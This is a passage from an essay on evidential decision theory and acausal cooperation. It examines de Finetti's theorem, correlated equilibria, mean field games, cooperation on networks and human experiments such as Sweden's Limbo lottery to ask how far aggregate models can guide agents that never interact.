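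The spread can be much smaller if p is close to 0 or 1. With a p of 0.99 and an r of one third, it is under 6 points. But the agent is then also almost certain of its own choice. If it defected, it would have to lower its estimate of the share to 66 percent.

### De Finetti's theorem and common noise

Around 1930 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeable choices in an infinite population always have a simple structure. *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) compares it to drawing a coin's weight at random and then flipping that coin again and again. If z is the coin's chance of landing on "cooperate" and μ is the distribution from which chance draws z, then the probability that k particular agents cooperate and n − k others defect is

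∫ z^k (1 − z)^(n−k) dμ(z)

*An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (2018) describes this as a mixture of independent sequences. The share of cooperators converges to z, but nobody knows z in advance. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) acknowledges that a random limit "may sound weird". It is like repeatedly flipping a coin picked at random from coins with different biases. Given the coin, the flips are independent and the share of heads approaches that coin's probability of heads, but someone who has seen only a few flips still doesn't know which coin was picked.

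In an infinite population, r is the variance of z divided by p(1 − p), so it is zero if the agent knows z. The postal worker's forecast in Oesterheld's example removed the evidential reason to cooperate because a reliable forecast of the share reveals z, and the choices are independent given z.

*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes that the theorem can fail for finite groups. For example, if exactly one of two agents will cooperate and each is equally likely to be the one, their choices are exchangeable but r is −1. A randomly drawn coin could not produce this, because uncertainty about a shared coin can only make choices more alike. Such exceptions hardly matter in large groups. The variance cannot be negative, so among a million exchangeable agents r cannot be lower than about −0.000001.

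Mean field games can also have a random aggregate, because of common noise. In the model that Delarue and colleagues study, player i's state changes according to

dX_i = b dt + σ dB_i + σ₀ dW

The noise B_i affects only player i, whereas W affects everyone, like a gust of wind that pushes all the pedestrians in a square the same way. As the number of players grows, the private noise averages out, and the distribution of the players' states approaches the distribution of one player's state given the path of W so far. This limit is random because W is random and does not average out.

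An observer who could not see W would find the players' movements strongly correlated. But the players can base their choices on W, so a player's own choice gives it no further information about the others. Its r is zero, as in a game without common noise. Delarue and his co-authors do not discuss evidential reasoning, but the zero follows from what their players know. A random aggregate therefore does not by itself give an agent an evidential reason to cooperate.

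### When the spread matters

In the public goods game, the spread does not matter to an agent that only wants the highest average payoff, because payoffs there are linear. Three populations, each with a p of one half and an r of one third, illustrate this:

- **Uniform:** beforehand, every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.
- **Copies:** a third of the population are exact copies of the agent, and the rest split evenly whatever it does.
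- **All or nothing:** there is a one in three chance that everyone makes the same choice as the agent. Otherwise, each of the others tosses a fair coin.

In all three populations, the agent should expect two thirds of the others to cooperate if it does and one third if it does not. With a benefit of $3 and a cost of $1, it expects to earn $1 either way, so it is indifferent. A risk-averse agent might still care which population it is in, because a cooperator among copies is sure to earn $1, while one in the uniform population has a one in nine chance of losing money.

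Suppose that the agents can fund a project that succeeds only if at least 60 percent of them cooperate. In the uniform population, the agent's own choice is one observation of the unknown share x. By Bayes's rule, the probability density of x changes from 1 to 2x if the agent cooperates and to 2(1 − x) if it defects. The chance of success is then 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, if it cooperates and 0.4², or 0.16, if it defects. Among copies, the share is two thirds if the agent cooperates and one third if it defects, so the project is certain to succeed in the first case and certain to fail in the second.

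If cooperating costs $1, the project must be worth a certain amount to the agent before an evidential decision theorist will cooperate:

| Population | Chance of success if the agent cooperates | Chance if it defects | Project must be worth more than | The same with a 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.64 | 0.16 | $2.08 | $2.38 |
| Copies | 1 | 0 | $1.00 | Never worthwhile |
| All or nothing | 0.33 | 0 | $3.00 | $3.00 |

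If the project is worth $1.50 to each agent, the agent should cooperate among copies but not in the other two populations, even though r is the same in all three. Raising the threshold to 70 percent makes the copies the least favourable population instead of the most, because the agent and its copies can bring the share only to 67 percent. These figures follow from the definitions, not from a published model, but they show that an agent facing a threshold needs to know the whole distribution of the share.

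The populations also differ in how much uncertainty remains once the agent has decided. In the copies population, the agent is uncertain about the total only because it is uncertain about its own choice, so deciding removes all the uncertainty. This is possible because some members are copies and others are not, which means the population is not exchangeable. In a large exchangeable population, the variance that remains after the agent has chosen is, on average, p(1 − p)r(1 − r). It is zero only if r is 0 or 1, and it is greatest when r is one half. In the uniform population, the standard deviation is still about 24 percentage points after the agent has chosen.

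The uniform distribution excludes Hofstadter's argument, though it may look like a neutral starting point for an agent that knows nothing about the others. Distributions that spread belief smoothly over all possible shares go back to Laplace, and *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) points out that they give zero probability to every member of an infinite sequence being the same. Hofstadter expected superrational players to all choose alike, so an agent that takes his argument seriously has to give that outcome some probability. If it gives even odds to the uniform population and to one in which everybody chooses alike, r rises to two thirds. The chance that the project reaches 60 percent becomes 0.82 if the agent cooperates and 0.08 if it does not.

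### Correlated equilibria in mean field games

Game theorists also describe correlated choices using correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of strategies from a publicly known distribution and privately recommends to each player their part of it. In equilibrium, nobody can gain by ignoring their recommendation while everyone else follows theirs. A traffic light acts as the mediator for drivers at a crossroads. *Correlated Equilibria for Mean Field Games with Progressive Strategies* (Bonesini, Campi and Fischer, 2022) notes that the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium if the mediator draws each player's recommendation independently.

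Campi and Fischer (2020) extended the idea to very large populations in *Correlated equilibria and mean field games*. They proved that correlated equilibria of symmetric finite games approach correlated solutions of the mean field game, and that each such solution gives approximate equilibria of the finite games. The population's path can remain random in the limit, even without common noise, because the mediator's lottery affects everyone.

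In their example, players start evenly divided between two places. They want to be where the majority is, and can accept a small penalty to become more likely to stay where they are. The mediator picks one of four paths for the population, each with equal probability. It tells half the players to do nothing, and they cannot work out which path it has picked. The others can infer the path with certainty from their instructions. Bonesini and her co-authors showed that such random paths can persist even if a player who deviates can watch the population and react to it.

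*Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (Muller, Elie and colleagues, 2022) describes the mediator's lottery as a probability distribution over population distributions. A player who receives a recommendation gives more weight to the populations in which that recommendation is common. In a one-shot game with two actions, this is the same calculation that turned the uniform density into 2x, and the lottery corresponds to de Finetti's μ.

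In a correlated equilibrium, a player learns about the others from the recommendation it receives, and its beliefs about them then stay the same whether or not it obeys. An evidential decision theorist relying on similarity instead treats its own choice as evidence about the others. An outside observer might find an r of 1 among players who all follow the same coin toss, but r is zero for a player who has seen the coin. That player is in the same position as the agent in the earlier tickle defence example who already knows about its upbringing.

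### What a shared signal can achieve

A mediator can help players settle on one of several equilibria. In Muller and colleagues' Suits game, people want to dress like everyone else, and a mediator can toss a coin and tell them all which of two fashions to wear. A mediator can sometimes also improve on every Nash equilibrium, particularly in a coarse correlated equilibrium, where players must decide whether to follow its advice before they hear it. A player who opts out has to choose a strategy without knowing the outcome of the mediator's lottery.

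An invented game between countries that cut their emissions shows how this works. A country that cuts a units when the average cut is m earns, in dollars,

m − m²/2 + ¾am + ¼a − a²/2

The first two terms are what a country gains from the average cut. The next two are what it gains from its own cut, which is worth more when others cut more, and the last is the cost of its cut. In the only Nash equilibrium, every country cuts 1 unit and earns $1. A planner would have them all cut 2.5 units and earn $1.56, but any one country could then earn $1.63 by cutting only 2.125 units.

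Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether the mediator asks all countries to cut 1.5 units or 2.5. Countries that commit in advance earn $1.44 on average. A country that opts out does best by cutting 1.75 units, which earns it $1.41 on average, so it prefers to commit. Committing earns more because a country's cut is most valuable when others are also cutting a lot, and only a committed country can match them. The arrangement would fail if countries could back out after hearing the recommendation, because a country asked for 2.5 units would cut only 2.125.

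In *Coarse correlated equilibria in linear quadratic mean field games*, Campi, Cannerozzi and Cartellier (2023) found the same pattern in a more elaborate emissions game, where simple lotteries gave much higher payoffs and larger emissions cuts than the Nash equilibrium. They proved that, in their class of games, a coarse correlated equilibrium with a predictable average is the Nash equilibrium, so any improvement requires a random aggregate. They also showed that no coarse correlated equilibrium can match the planner's payoff unless the planner's solution is a Nash equilibrium.

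The lottery can come from within the game, unlike common noise. Cannerozzi and Ferrari (2024), in *Cooperation, Correlation and Competition in Ergodic N-Player Games and Mean-Field Games*, stress that the mediator chooses it as part of its advice. A mediator may not be necessary, however. *Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Campi, Cannerozzi and Tzouanas, 2026) builds on the fact that coarse correlated equilibria can arise from no-regret learning, in which players adjust over many rounds until no fixed alternative would have served them better on average. Such learning requires repeated play with feedback, which agents who never interact do not have.

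No signal can sustain cooperation if defecting is better whatever the others do. Muller and colleagues proved that a game with a strictly dominant strategy has only one coarse correlated equilibrium, in which everybody plays that strategy. Their example is the mean field prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains by opting out of any lottery that might assign it to cooperate, because opting out doesn't change the other players' assignments. An evidential decision theorist in the same game would cooperate if r were above one quarter, because it would expect others to defect too if it did.

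## Unequal influence, local interaction and multiple equilibria

The aggregate models described so far mostly assume that agents are alike, that no single agent has much effect on the total, that everyone responds to the same total, and that there is only one equilibrium. Many populations violate at least one of these assumptions. Theorists have adapted the models to each case, but an agent needs more information to use the adapted versions.

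### Populations whose members differ

In the isolation game, everyone valued staying home at 40 cents. Suppose instead that the young half of the population values it at 40 cents and the old half at 70 cents. Going out still pays 1 − p dollars, where p is the share of people who are out. In equilibrium, all the young go out and all the old stay home, so p is 50 percent. A model with one kind of player, who values staying home at the average of 55 cents, predicts that 45 percent of each group will go out. This prediction is close to the right total but badly wrong about who goes out.

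A multi-population mean field game divides the players into K populations. Laurière explains that players within a population are homogeneous, but populations can differ in their costs and in how they respond to one another. In equilibrium, each population's strategy must be a best response to all K distributions and must reproduce that population's own distribution. If the populations are infinite, a modeller can turn this into an ordinary mean field game by adding a fixed population label to each player's state.

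For K populations, the repair requires each population's size and payoffs, plus up to K² numbers for how strongly the populations affect one another. An evidential decision theorist would also need a separate decision correlation for each pair of populations, so ten populations could require a hundred correlations.

Laurière also describes games in which the members of each population cooperate with one another but not with other populations. In evidential terms, this resembles a world in which r is 1 within each population and 0 between them. In the public goods game with a benefit of $3 and a cost of $1, a population would then contribute only if it made up more than a third of the total. With four populations of equal size, none would contribute. Laurière writes only about games, so the evidential reading is an inference from the definitions.

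### One agent with 30 percent of the resources

Suppose that one agent in the public goods game holds 30 percent of all resources, and a million small agents hold equal shares of the rest. Each agent contributes either everything it has or nothing. Every dollar contributed creates $3 of benefits, which the agents now share in proportion to their resources.

The large agent gets back 90 cents of every dollar it contributes, so it is only 10 cents short of having a causal reason to contribute. If it held more than a third of the resources, it would contribute regardless of what the others did. As an evidential decision theorist, it needs an r of only about 0.05 to contribute.

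The small agents' position is more complicated. Decision correlation, as defined earlier, concerns a randomly chosen other agent. That agent is almost certain to be small, so r leaves out the owner of 30 percent of the resources. A small agent should instead weight its correlations by resources and contribute if

0.3r_L + 0.7r_S > 1/3

where r_L is its correlation with the large agent and r_S its correlation with other small agents. If r_L is zero, r_S must be above 0.48. If r_L is 1, r_S needs to be only about 0.05. But r_L alone can't provide a sufficient reason, because even a perfect correlation with the large agent is worth only 90 cents per dollar.

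A large agent also makes the total harder to predict. If all the agents toss fair coins independently, the small agents will contribute almost exactly half of what they have, which is 35 percent of all resources. The large agent adds either 30 percent or nothing, so the total will be close to either 35 or 65 percent. The total varies as much as it would with just 11 equal agents.

The standard fix is a mean field game with a major player. In the version Laurière presents, the population's distribution depends on the random shocks that affect the major player, so it stays random even with infinitely many minor players. Each minor player must track the major player's state as well as the distribution, which brings back one individual model alongside the aggregate one. The major player can't take the distribution as fixed, because its own actions change the distribution. It takes the minor players'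 strategy as fixed instead.

The outcome also depends on whether the major player can commit first. Take the emissions game from the discussion of correlated equilibria, in which a country's own cut is worth more when others cut more. Suppose one country now accounts for 30 percent of the world's resources, with all cuts and payoffs measured relative to each country's size.

| | Large country's cut | Others' cut | Large country's payoff | Others' payoff |
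|---|---|---|---|---|
| No large country | – | 1.00 | – | $1.00 |
| All choose at once | 1.46 | 1.22 | $1.17 | $1.20 |
| Large country commits first | 2.05 | 1.50 | $1.25 | $1.40 |
| A planner chooses for all | 2.50 | 2.50 | $1.56 | $1.56 |

The large country cuts more than the others because its cut noticeably raises the average, from which it benefits. If it commits first, which economists call a Stackelberg game, each unit it cuts also leads the others to cut almost half a unit more. All the improvements in the middle two rows are causal, so they do not depend on r. The small countries gain more than the large one because they benefit from its cuts without having to make them.

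Games with a major player are much harder to solve than ordinary mean field games. Laurière knows of no general numerical method for them in continuous time and space. If the minor players have several possible equilibria, a major player that moves first must decide whether to expect the best or the worst of them.

### Networks in which everyone has many neighbours

In many populations, agents respond mainly to the people around them rather than to the whole population. Graphon games describe this when each player has very many neighbours. In the finite version, w_ij is the strength of the interaction between players i and j, and player i responds to a distribution in which each other player j has weight w_ij. As the population grows, a function W, called a graphon, replaces the table of weights. Each player has a label between 0 and 1, and W(u, v) is the strength of the interaction between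 players labelled u and v.

Every player can therefore face a different distribution. To work out which one it faces, a player needs to know its own label, the graphon, and how players with each label behave. That is much more information than a single distribution, but less than a list of who knows whom. A multi-population game is the special case in which W is constant within blocks of labels. Sometimes the extra detail makes no difference, as in a result by François Delarue, cited by Laurière, that the game converges to an ordinary mean field game if each pair of players is linked at random with the same probability.

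Graphons work because the actions of a player's many neighbours average out, as those of the whole population do in the basic model. This requires the number of neighbours to grow in proportion to the population. If everyone has four neighbours, the proportion is four in a million for a population of a million and falls towards zero as the population grows, so the limiting graphon is zero everywhere. Laurière mentions several extensions to sparser networks, but with only four neighbours, each one's actions still matter too much to average out.

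### Cooperation among a few neighbours

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) shows how much local interaction can matter. In its model, each individual occupies a node of a network and has k neighbours. A cooperator gives each neighbour a benefit b and loses c each time. At each step, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with their offspring, with chances proportional to their fitness (death–birth updating).

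Consider a cooperator and a defector who are competing for the same empty place. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Cooperators tend to live near their own relatives, and Ohtsuki and colleagues calculated that under weak selection the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperative neighbour than the defector. That neighbour gives it an extra b, but it pays ck for its own generosity. The cooperator therefore does better if b − ck is positive, or

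b/c > k

When the benefit of cooperating, b, exceeds its cost, c, multiplied by the number of neighbours, k, a single cooperator's strategy takes over more often than it would by chance alone, and a single defector's takes over less often. If b is $3 and c is $1, b − ck is $1 with two neighbours and −$1 with four, so selection favours cooperation in the first case and defection in the second. A model in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else predicts defection in both cases.

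Dividing the condition by k gives b/k > c. This is Hamilton's rule with 1/k in place of relatedness, a similarity that Ohtsuki and colleagues point out.

The derivation assumes weak selection, a population much larger than k, and the same number of neighbours for everyone. In simulations with 100 and 500 individuals, the condition was necessary for selection to favour cooperation but not quite sufficient. The simulations matched the condition better in the larger population, and worse on irregular networks with many links.

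The result also depends heavily on how strategies spread. Under imitation updating, a random individual either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness. Under birth–death updating, an individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.

| How strategies spread | Condition for cooperation | Two neighbours, b/c = 3 | Four neighbours, b/c = 3 |
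|---|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | b/c > k | Favoured | Not favoured |
| Imitation | b/c > k + 2 | Not favoured | Not favoured |
| Birth–death | None | Not favoured | Not favoured |

Birth–death updating never favours cooperation because the competing cooperator and defector are next to each other. The defector benefits from the cooperator it is competing with, which cancels out the cooperator's extra neighbour. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that this holds for every initial arrangement of cooperators and defectors if everyone has the same number of neighbours. A model of cooperation on a network therefore has to specify the update rule as well as the network.

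### Networks of any shape

Real networks are irregular, and some ties are stronger than others. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found the exact condition for any such network under death–birth updating and weak selection. Selection favours cooperation if

b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂

The quantity t_n is the average time two random walkers take to meet if they start at the two ends of an n-step random walk through the network. The n-step walk follows stronger ties more often. The two walkers trace ancestry backward, so two individuals whose walkers meet quickly probably have a recent common ancestor and the same strategy.

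A cooperator competes for empty places with individuals two steps away. It receives benefits from its neighbours, one step away, while its competitor receives them from individuals typically three steps from the cooperator. Cooperation can succeed only if the cooperator's neighbours resemble it more than the competitor's neighbours do, that is, only if t₃ − t₁ is positive.

In a star, where one central individual is linked to everyone else, any walk with an odd number of steps goes from the centre to the edge or from the edge to the centre. That makes t₁ equal to t₃, so no benefit is large enough for cooperation to succeed. Linking the centres of two large stars lowers the required ratio b/c to 5/2, so cooperation succeeds at a ratio of 3.

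Strong ties between pairs help most. Suppose again that everyone has four neighbours, but that one tie is w times as strong as each of the other three. The required ratio in a large population is then (w + 3)²/(w² + 3). It is 4 when all ties are equal and falls below 3 when w is greater than 3. Four neighbours can therefore support cooperation if one tie is stronger than the other three combined.

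A summary of the network may leave out details that affect the ratio required for cooperation. Allen and colleagues calculated this ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals. It was positive for 71 percent of them, so a large enough benefit would support cooperation in those networks. The positive ratios were always higher than the average number of neighbours, but they varied a good deal among networks with the same average. Even a full list of how many neighbours each individual has does not determine the ratio, since Allen and colleagues found networks of six individuals with identical lists and different ratios.

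The exact condition requires a meeting time for every pair of individuals. For a million individuals, that is about 500 billion numbers, as many as the pairwise correlations that made individual models impractical. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, found that a single number, the effective degree, captures the effects of a network's structure when every individual's ties have the same total strength. Strong selection is harder to deal with than weak selection, because no efficient method can predict its outcome on every network unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

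### When a model has one equilibrium

Even a population of identical, negligible agents who all respond to the same total can have several equilibria. When it does, an agent cannot predict from the model which equilibrium will occur.

Lasry and Lions's monotonicity condition rules this out. Let F(x, m) be the cost of being in state x when the population's distribution is m, and let m_x be the share of the population in state x. The condition is that for any two distributions m and m′,

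Σ_x [F(x, m) − F(x, m′)](m_x − m′_x) ≥ 0

Roughly, a state must become less attractive, compared with the others, as more people move into it. In the isolation game, the sum is (p − p′)², which is never negative. If going out became more attractive as more people went out, the sum would be negative, and the game could have two equilibria, one with everyone out and one with everyone home.

Monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary for a unique equilibrium. Cecchin and Dianetti (2026) note in *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* that a game also has a single equilibrium if it lasts only a short time.

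### A game with three equilibria

Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2019), in *On the convergence problem in mean field games*, studied a simple game that violates the condition. Each player is in one of two states, A or B, and can switch between them. A player who switches an average of a times per unit of time loses a²/2 per unit of time. When the game ends at time T, players in A receive m and players in B receive −m, where m is the share of players in A minus the share in B. Everyone therefore wants to end up in the majority, and wants that majority to be large.

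The mean field game has one equilibrium if T is less than one half and always has three if T is more than 2. Suppose that T is 3 and that 60 percent of players start in A. Solving the equation that Cecchin and colleagues give for the final distribution produces these three equilibria:

| Share that ends in A | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 97% | 0.75 |
| 48% | 0.00 |
| 4% | 0.62 |

Each equilibrium is self-fulfilling. For example, if everyone expects nearly all players to end in B, those who start in A will pay to leave, even though they are the majority at the start.

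The finite game has only one equilibrium. Its players can see how many others are in each state, and Cecchin and colleagues proved that a player who is already with the majority never chooses to switch. The initial majority can therefore only grow. As the number of players N increases, the population's path approaches the first equilibrium in the table, and the average error per player is at most C/√N. C becomes very large if the initial split is close to even.

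The approximation results described earlier don't determine which of the three equilibria will occur. If players in a large finite game all follow the strategies from any one of them, a single player could gain almost nothing by deviating. An agent that knew only this would have to treat 97, 48 and 4 percent as equally good predictions. To choose correctly, it also needs to know the initial distribution and that the other players can observe it.

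If exactly half the players start in each state, simulations suggest that A and B each win half the time, though Cecchin and colleagues did not prove this. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom (2018), in *Selection of equilibria in a linear quadratic mean-field game*, proved a similar result for a related game with three equilibria, labelled −1, 0 and 1. As the number of players grows, the finite game ends up near −1 or 1, each with probability one half. The players' independent random shocks add up to a disturbance of order 1/√N, enough to tip a balanced population one way or the other.

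The lowest-cost equilibrium in that game is 0, and the finite game does not select it. In the example with 60 percent in A, the finite game happens to select the equilibrium with the highest average payoff, but agents can't count on this in general.

Equilibrium selection is well understood only in special cases. Cecchin and Dianetti studied a class of potential games, in which the players' incentives all derive from a single function. They showed that the finite games approach only equilibria that solve an optimisation problem based on that function, and that this leaves a single candidate for almost every initial average. They describe the general question as largely open. Finite games can also have several equilibria, and *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* (2025) gives examples in which some of these do not approach any mean field equilibrium. Random mutations can also select an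 equilibrium over very long periods, as in the stag hunt.

### What remains for agents who never interact

Agents who never interact have no neighbours to help, copy or replace, so the results about networks don't apply to them. But they may still resemble some distant agents more than others. A function like a graphon could describe this if it gave the correlation between two kinds of agent instead of the strength of their interaction, but that would be a new use of graphons.

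Unequal influence matters even when agents cannot observe a large agent and follow its lead. Suppose that 1 percent of agents hold 90 percent of the resources, and that an agent's r is 0.1 with these rich agents and 0.5 with the rest. Its average r across all agents is almost 0.5, well above the one third required for cooperation in the public goods game. Weighted by resources, however, the average is 0.14, so the agent should defect. An agent that estimates how many others reason as it does must therefore also estimate what resources they control.

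Multiple equilibria also remain a problem, and the mechanisms that select among them in finite games are unavailable here. Selection in the two-state model relies on players seeing which side is ahead, and selection by mutation requires many rounds of play.

Correlation can take the place of observation in some games. In the stag hunt, hunting stag is better than hunting hare if the hunter expects more than three quarters of the others to hunt stag. Exact copies who are evidential decision theorists can be sure they will all choose alike, so they hunt stag and get 4 instead of 3. With weaker correlation, the initial forecast also matters. If the agent gives each other hunter an even chance of hunting stag before taking its own choice into account, it needs an r above 0.5 to hunt stag itself. If it gives them only a 20 percent chance, it needs an r above 0.69. In the public goods game, the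 required r was the same whatever the forecast.

Correlation helps less when agents want different things, because it does not determine which compromise to choose, as in the cake example. Treutlein suggests that bargaining solutions that follow from plausible axioms could serve as focal points, which agents might each find without communicating.

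## Tests on human populations

Economists have tested whether equilibrium predicts how large groups behave, mostly in games that the same people play many times. Psychologists have tested whether people treat their own choices as evidence about others, mostly with choices made only once.

### The Swedish lowest-number lottery

In January 2007 the Swedish state gambling company, Svenska Spel, launched a daily lottery called Limbo. Players bet 10 kronor, about one euro, on a whole number from 1 to 99,999, and could place up to six bets. The player who had bet on the lowest number chosen by only one person won at least 100,000 kronor.

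The economists Robert Östling, Joseph Tao-yi Wang, Eileen Chou and Colin Camerer studied the lottery's first seven weeks, when it averaged 53,783 bets a day, in *Testing Game Theory in the Field* (2011). They modeled the lottery as one of Myerson's Poisson games, in which the number of players is random. The number of bets varied far more from day to day than a Poisson distribution allows, but the equilibrium for a fixed number of players is almost the same as the Poisson equilibrium.

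In equilibrium, every number that people play must offer the same chance of winning. A bet on k wins if nobody else chose k and no lower number has exactly one bet. If f_k is the expected number of bets on k, setting the chances for k and k + 1 equal gives

e^(f_{k+1}) = e^(f_k) − f_k

*Equilibrium strategy and population-size effects in lowest unique bid auctions* (Pigolotti, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2011) showed that f₁, the expected number of bets on the number 1, is ln(n + 1), where n is the expected total number of bets. About 11 people should therefore bet on 1 each day. The expected number of bets falls slowly to about 10 for numbers around 2,500, then drops to almost zero near 5,500. Few players can have calculated this distribution.

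Mohlin, Östling and Wang (2018), in *Learning by Similarity-weighted Imitation in Winner-takes-all Games*, give weekly figures for the same lottery:

| | Week 1 | Week 7 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number chosen | 4,512 | 2,484 | 2,595 |
| Median number chosen | 1,203 | 1,936 | 2,542 |
| Average winning number | 1,159 | 1,982 | 2,595 |
| Overlap with the equilibrium distribution | 45% | 73% | 87% |

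Wang and Östling found in *Field and Lab Convergence in Poisson LUPI Games* that people at first chose very low and very high numbers too often. Most of the improvement came in the first three weeks, when the overlap between the actual bets and the equilibrium prediction rose to 65 percent. Even if everyone followed the equilibrium strategy, the overlap would be only 87 percent, because chance would make the actual bets uneven.

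In their *Online Appendix for "Testing Game Theory in the Field"*, Östling and his co-authors report that play never quite reached equilibrium, and that the difference was statistically significant in every week. Bets in the first week looked most like the equilibrium of a lottery with 22,319 bets, and those in the last week like that of a lottery with 41,549, as if players underestimated how many rivals they had. A cognitive hierarchy model, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason about one another, fitted better throughout. But the researchers estimated its two parameters from the bets, while the equilibrium has no parameters to estimate.

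### Learning from the winners

Svenska Spel announced the winning numbers every day on television and online. Mohlin and his co-authors think players moved towards numbers near previous winners. In their model, each winning number makes nearby numbers more popular, and the effect fades to nothing about 2,000 numbers away. The model's squared error was less than half that of the equilibrium prediction, though it had the advantage of starting from the actual first-day bets. Learning only from one's own wins would have been far too slow, since most players never won.

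Imitation works in this game because it draws players to numbers that too few people choose. If too few people bet between 3,000 and 5,000, each bet there is more likely to win than a bet elsewhere. Winners then come from that range more often than its popularity would suggest, and imitators start betting there. Mohlin and colleagues proved that a simplified version of this process approximately follows the replicator equation, sped up by a factor equal to the expected number of players. If the process converges, it almost surely converges to the equilibrium.

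In a laboratory version, about 27 players per round chose numbers up to 99, and the winning number was the only thing they learned about the others' choices. The overlap with equilibrium rose from 63 percent in the first seven rounds to 73 percent in the last seven. Perfect equilibrium play would have produced about 74 percent.

Results are less encouraging for online auctions in which the lowest unique bid wins. Pigolotti and colleagues examined 724 of these auctions, with 26 to 4,748 bids each. The equilibrium matched the bids very well in auctions with fewer than 200 bids and badly in those with more than 2,000, where some intermediate bids had over 60 times the equilibrium chance of winning. The researchers suggest that large populations adapt too slowly to reach equilibrium, as they do in simulations of the ordinary replicator equation.

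Size alone cannot explain the difference, because the Swedish lottery was more than ten times as large as the largest auction and still moved a long way towards equilibrium. The quality of the feedback may matter more. The lottery repeated the same game every day for an audience that heard the result, while the auctions varied in size and their players changed. Neither group of researchers tested this explanation directly.

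Limbo lasted less than two months. According to The Local's *Game stopped after cheat allegations*, Svenska Spel closed it after a newspaper reported that organised groups were winning up to 90,000 kronor at a time. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Learning to play*, David Sumpter points out that most winning numbers lay between 1,000 and 3,500, so a group could cover that range for 25,000 kronor and be almost sure of the main prize. This would take 417 people placing six bets each. The Poisson model assumes that players choose independently, but members of such a group coordinate their choices. If groups were active in the later weeks, they may have caused some of the apparent learning.

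### The right total from the wrong individuals

Market entry games resemble the isolation game. In the version that Sundali and Seale describe in *The Value of Cheap-talk and Costly Signals in Coordinating Market Entry Decisions* (2004), 20 players learn the capacity of a market, c, and each privately decides whether to enter. Staying out pays 1, and entering pays 1 + 2(c − e), where e is the number who enter. If c is 8, the game is in equilibrium when seven or eight players enter, but the rules don't specify which players those should be.

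Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, found that groups of 20 quickly reached roughly the equilibrium level of entry. Individual players entered at different rates, although the symmetric equilibrium requires them all to enter at the same rate. *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* (1998) reports large differences between players that did not shrink with practice. In some versions of the game with stronger competition to enter, even total entry has failed to converge.

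In *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, Duffy and Hopkins (2004) varied what players could see. Nine groups of six students played 100 rounds of a game in which every equilibrium has between 1.1 and 2.1 entrants on average. Three groups knew neither the payoff rule nor that other people were involved. They only chose between two options and saw what they earned. These groups averaged 1.65, 1.92 and 2.10 entrants, all within the equilibrium range. A population can therefore produce roughly the equilibrium total even if none of its members reason about the population.

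Another three groups knew the payoffs and saw the total number of entrants after every round. They did no better, averaging 2.13, 2.17 and 2.39. The last three groups also saw what each player had chosen. Two of them eventually settled into an exact equilibrium, in which the same two players always entered and the other four always stayed out. The learning theories that Duffy and Hopkins considered predicted that this extra information would make no difference. Three groups per condition is a small sample, but the results suggest that knowing the total did not help people work out whether they themselves should enter.

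The equilibrium is also a poor outcome for the group. With 20 players and a capacity of 8, total earnings are 34 if seven enter, 20 if eight enter, and 52 if only four enter. Sundali and Seale note that players in earlier experiments never moved towards the better outcome. In their own experiment, they let 80 people announce their intentions before choosing, and in half the groups they charged a penalty to anyone who then chose differently. Neither the announcements nor the penalty had much effect on entry.

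Players who expected others to adopt the same rule as themselves would have entered less often. The actual players did not, which is what one would expect if they treated decision correlation, r, as roughly zero. After many rounds they had good reason to, because experience had shown them how many others would enter, much as the postal worker's forecast does in Oesterheld's example. This interpretation goes beyond the experiments, which did not measure how similar players thought the others were. But it suggests that the feedback that helps a population reach equilibrium also weakens each member's evidential reason to cooperate, which would complicate using an aggregate model to support acausal coordination.

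### Before there is any feedback

Agents who never observe one another cannot learn from earlier rounds, so first-round behaviour is the closest human comparison. Mohlin and colleagues had groups of about 30 people in Taipei choose numbers, with a prize for whoever was closest to 0.3 times the group's median plus 5. If everyone expects the median to be x, the best choice is 0.3x + 5, which equals x when x is about 7. In the first round, 9 percent of players chose 7, rising to 62 percent by the fifth round and 95 percent by the tenth.

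In another of their games, the winner was the player closest to 50 among those whose number nobody else had chosen. In the first round, 26 percent of players chose 50, which made it a very poor choice.

An equilibrium model would have predicted play poorly in either first round, even though the players knew the rules and all came from the same university's subject pool. A model of limited reasoning might do better, but someone has to choose its parameters. In the Swedish lottery, the best-fitting average number of reasoning steps rose from 1.8 in the first week to 6.1 in the last. An agent that had never seen its population play would not know which figure to use.

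### Choosing an action for the news it brings

In a single choice without feedback, people's similarity to one another could still give them an evidential reason to cooperate. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested whether people choose actions that are signs of good outcomes but do not cause them. In one experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some were told that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of good health, and others were told that tolerating it for less time was a sign of good health. The students' tolerance tended to shift in the direction they had been told was healthy.

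In the second experiment, participants imagined supporting one of two parties in an election. Some read that the result would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers, and others read that it would depend on voters who supported neither party. One vote has the same tiny effect in both cases. In the first case, but not the second, a supporter's decision to vote is also a sign that the deciding group will favour their party. Participants who read the first version were more willing to vote. This is close to what an evidential decision theorist would do, although participants were only stating intentions about an imaginary election, which took no effort.

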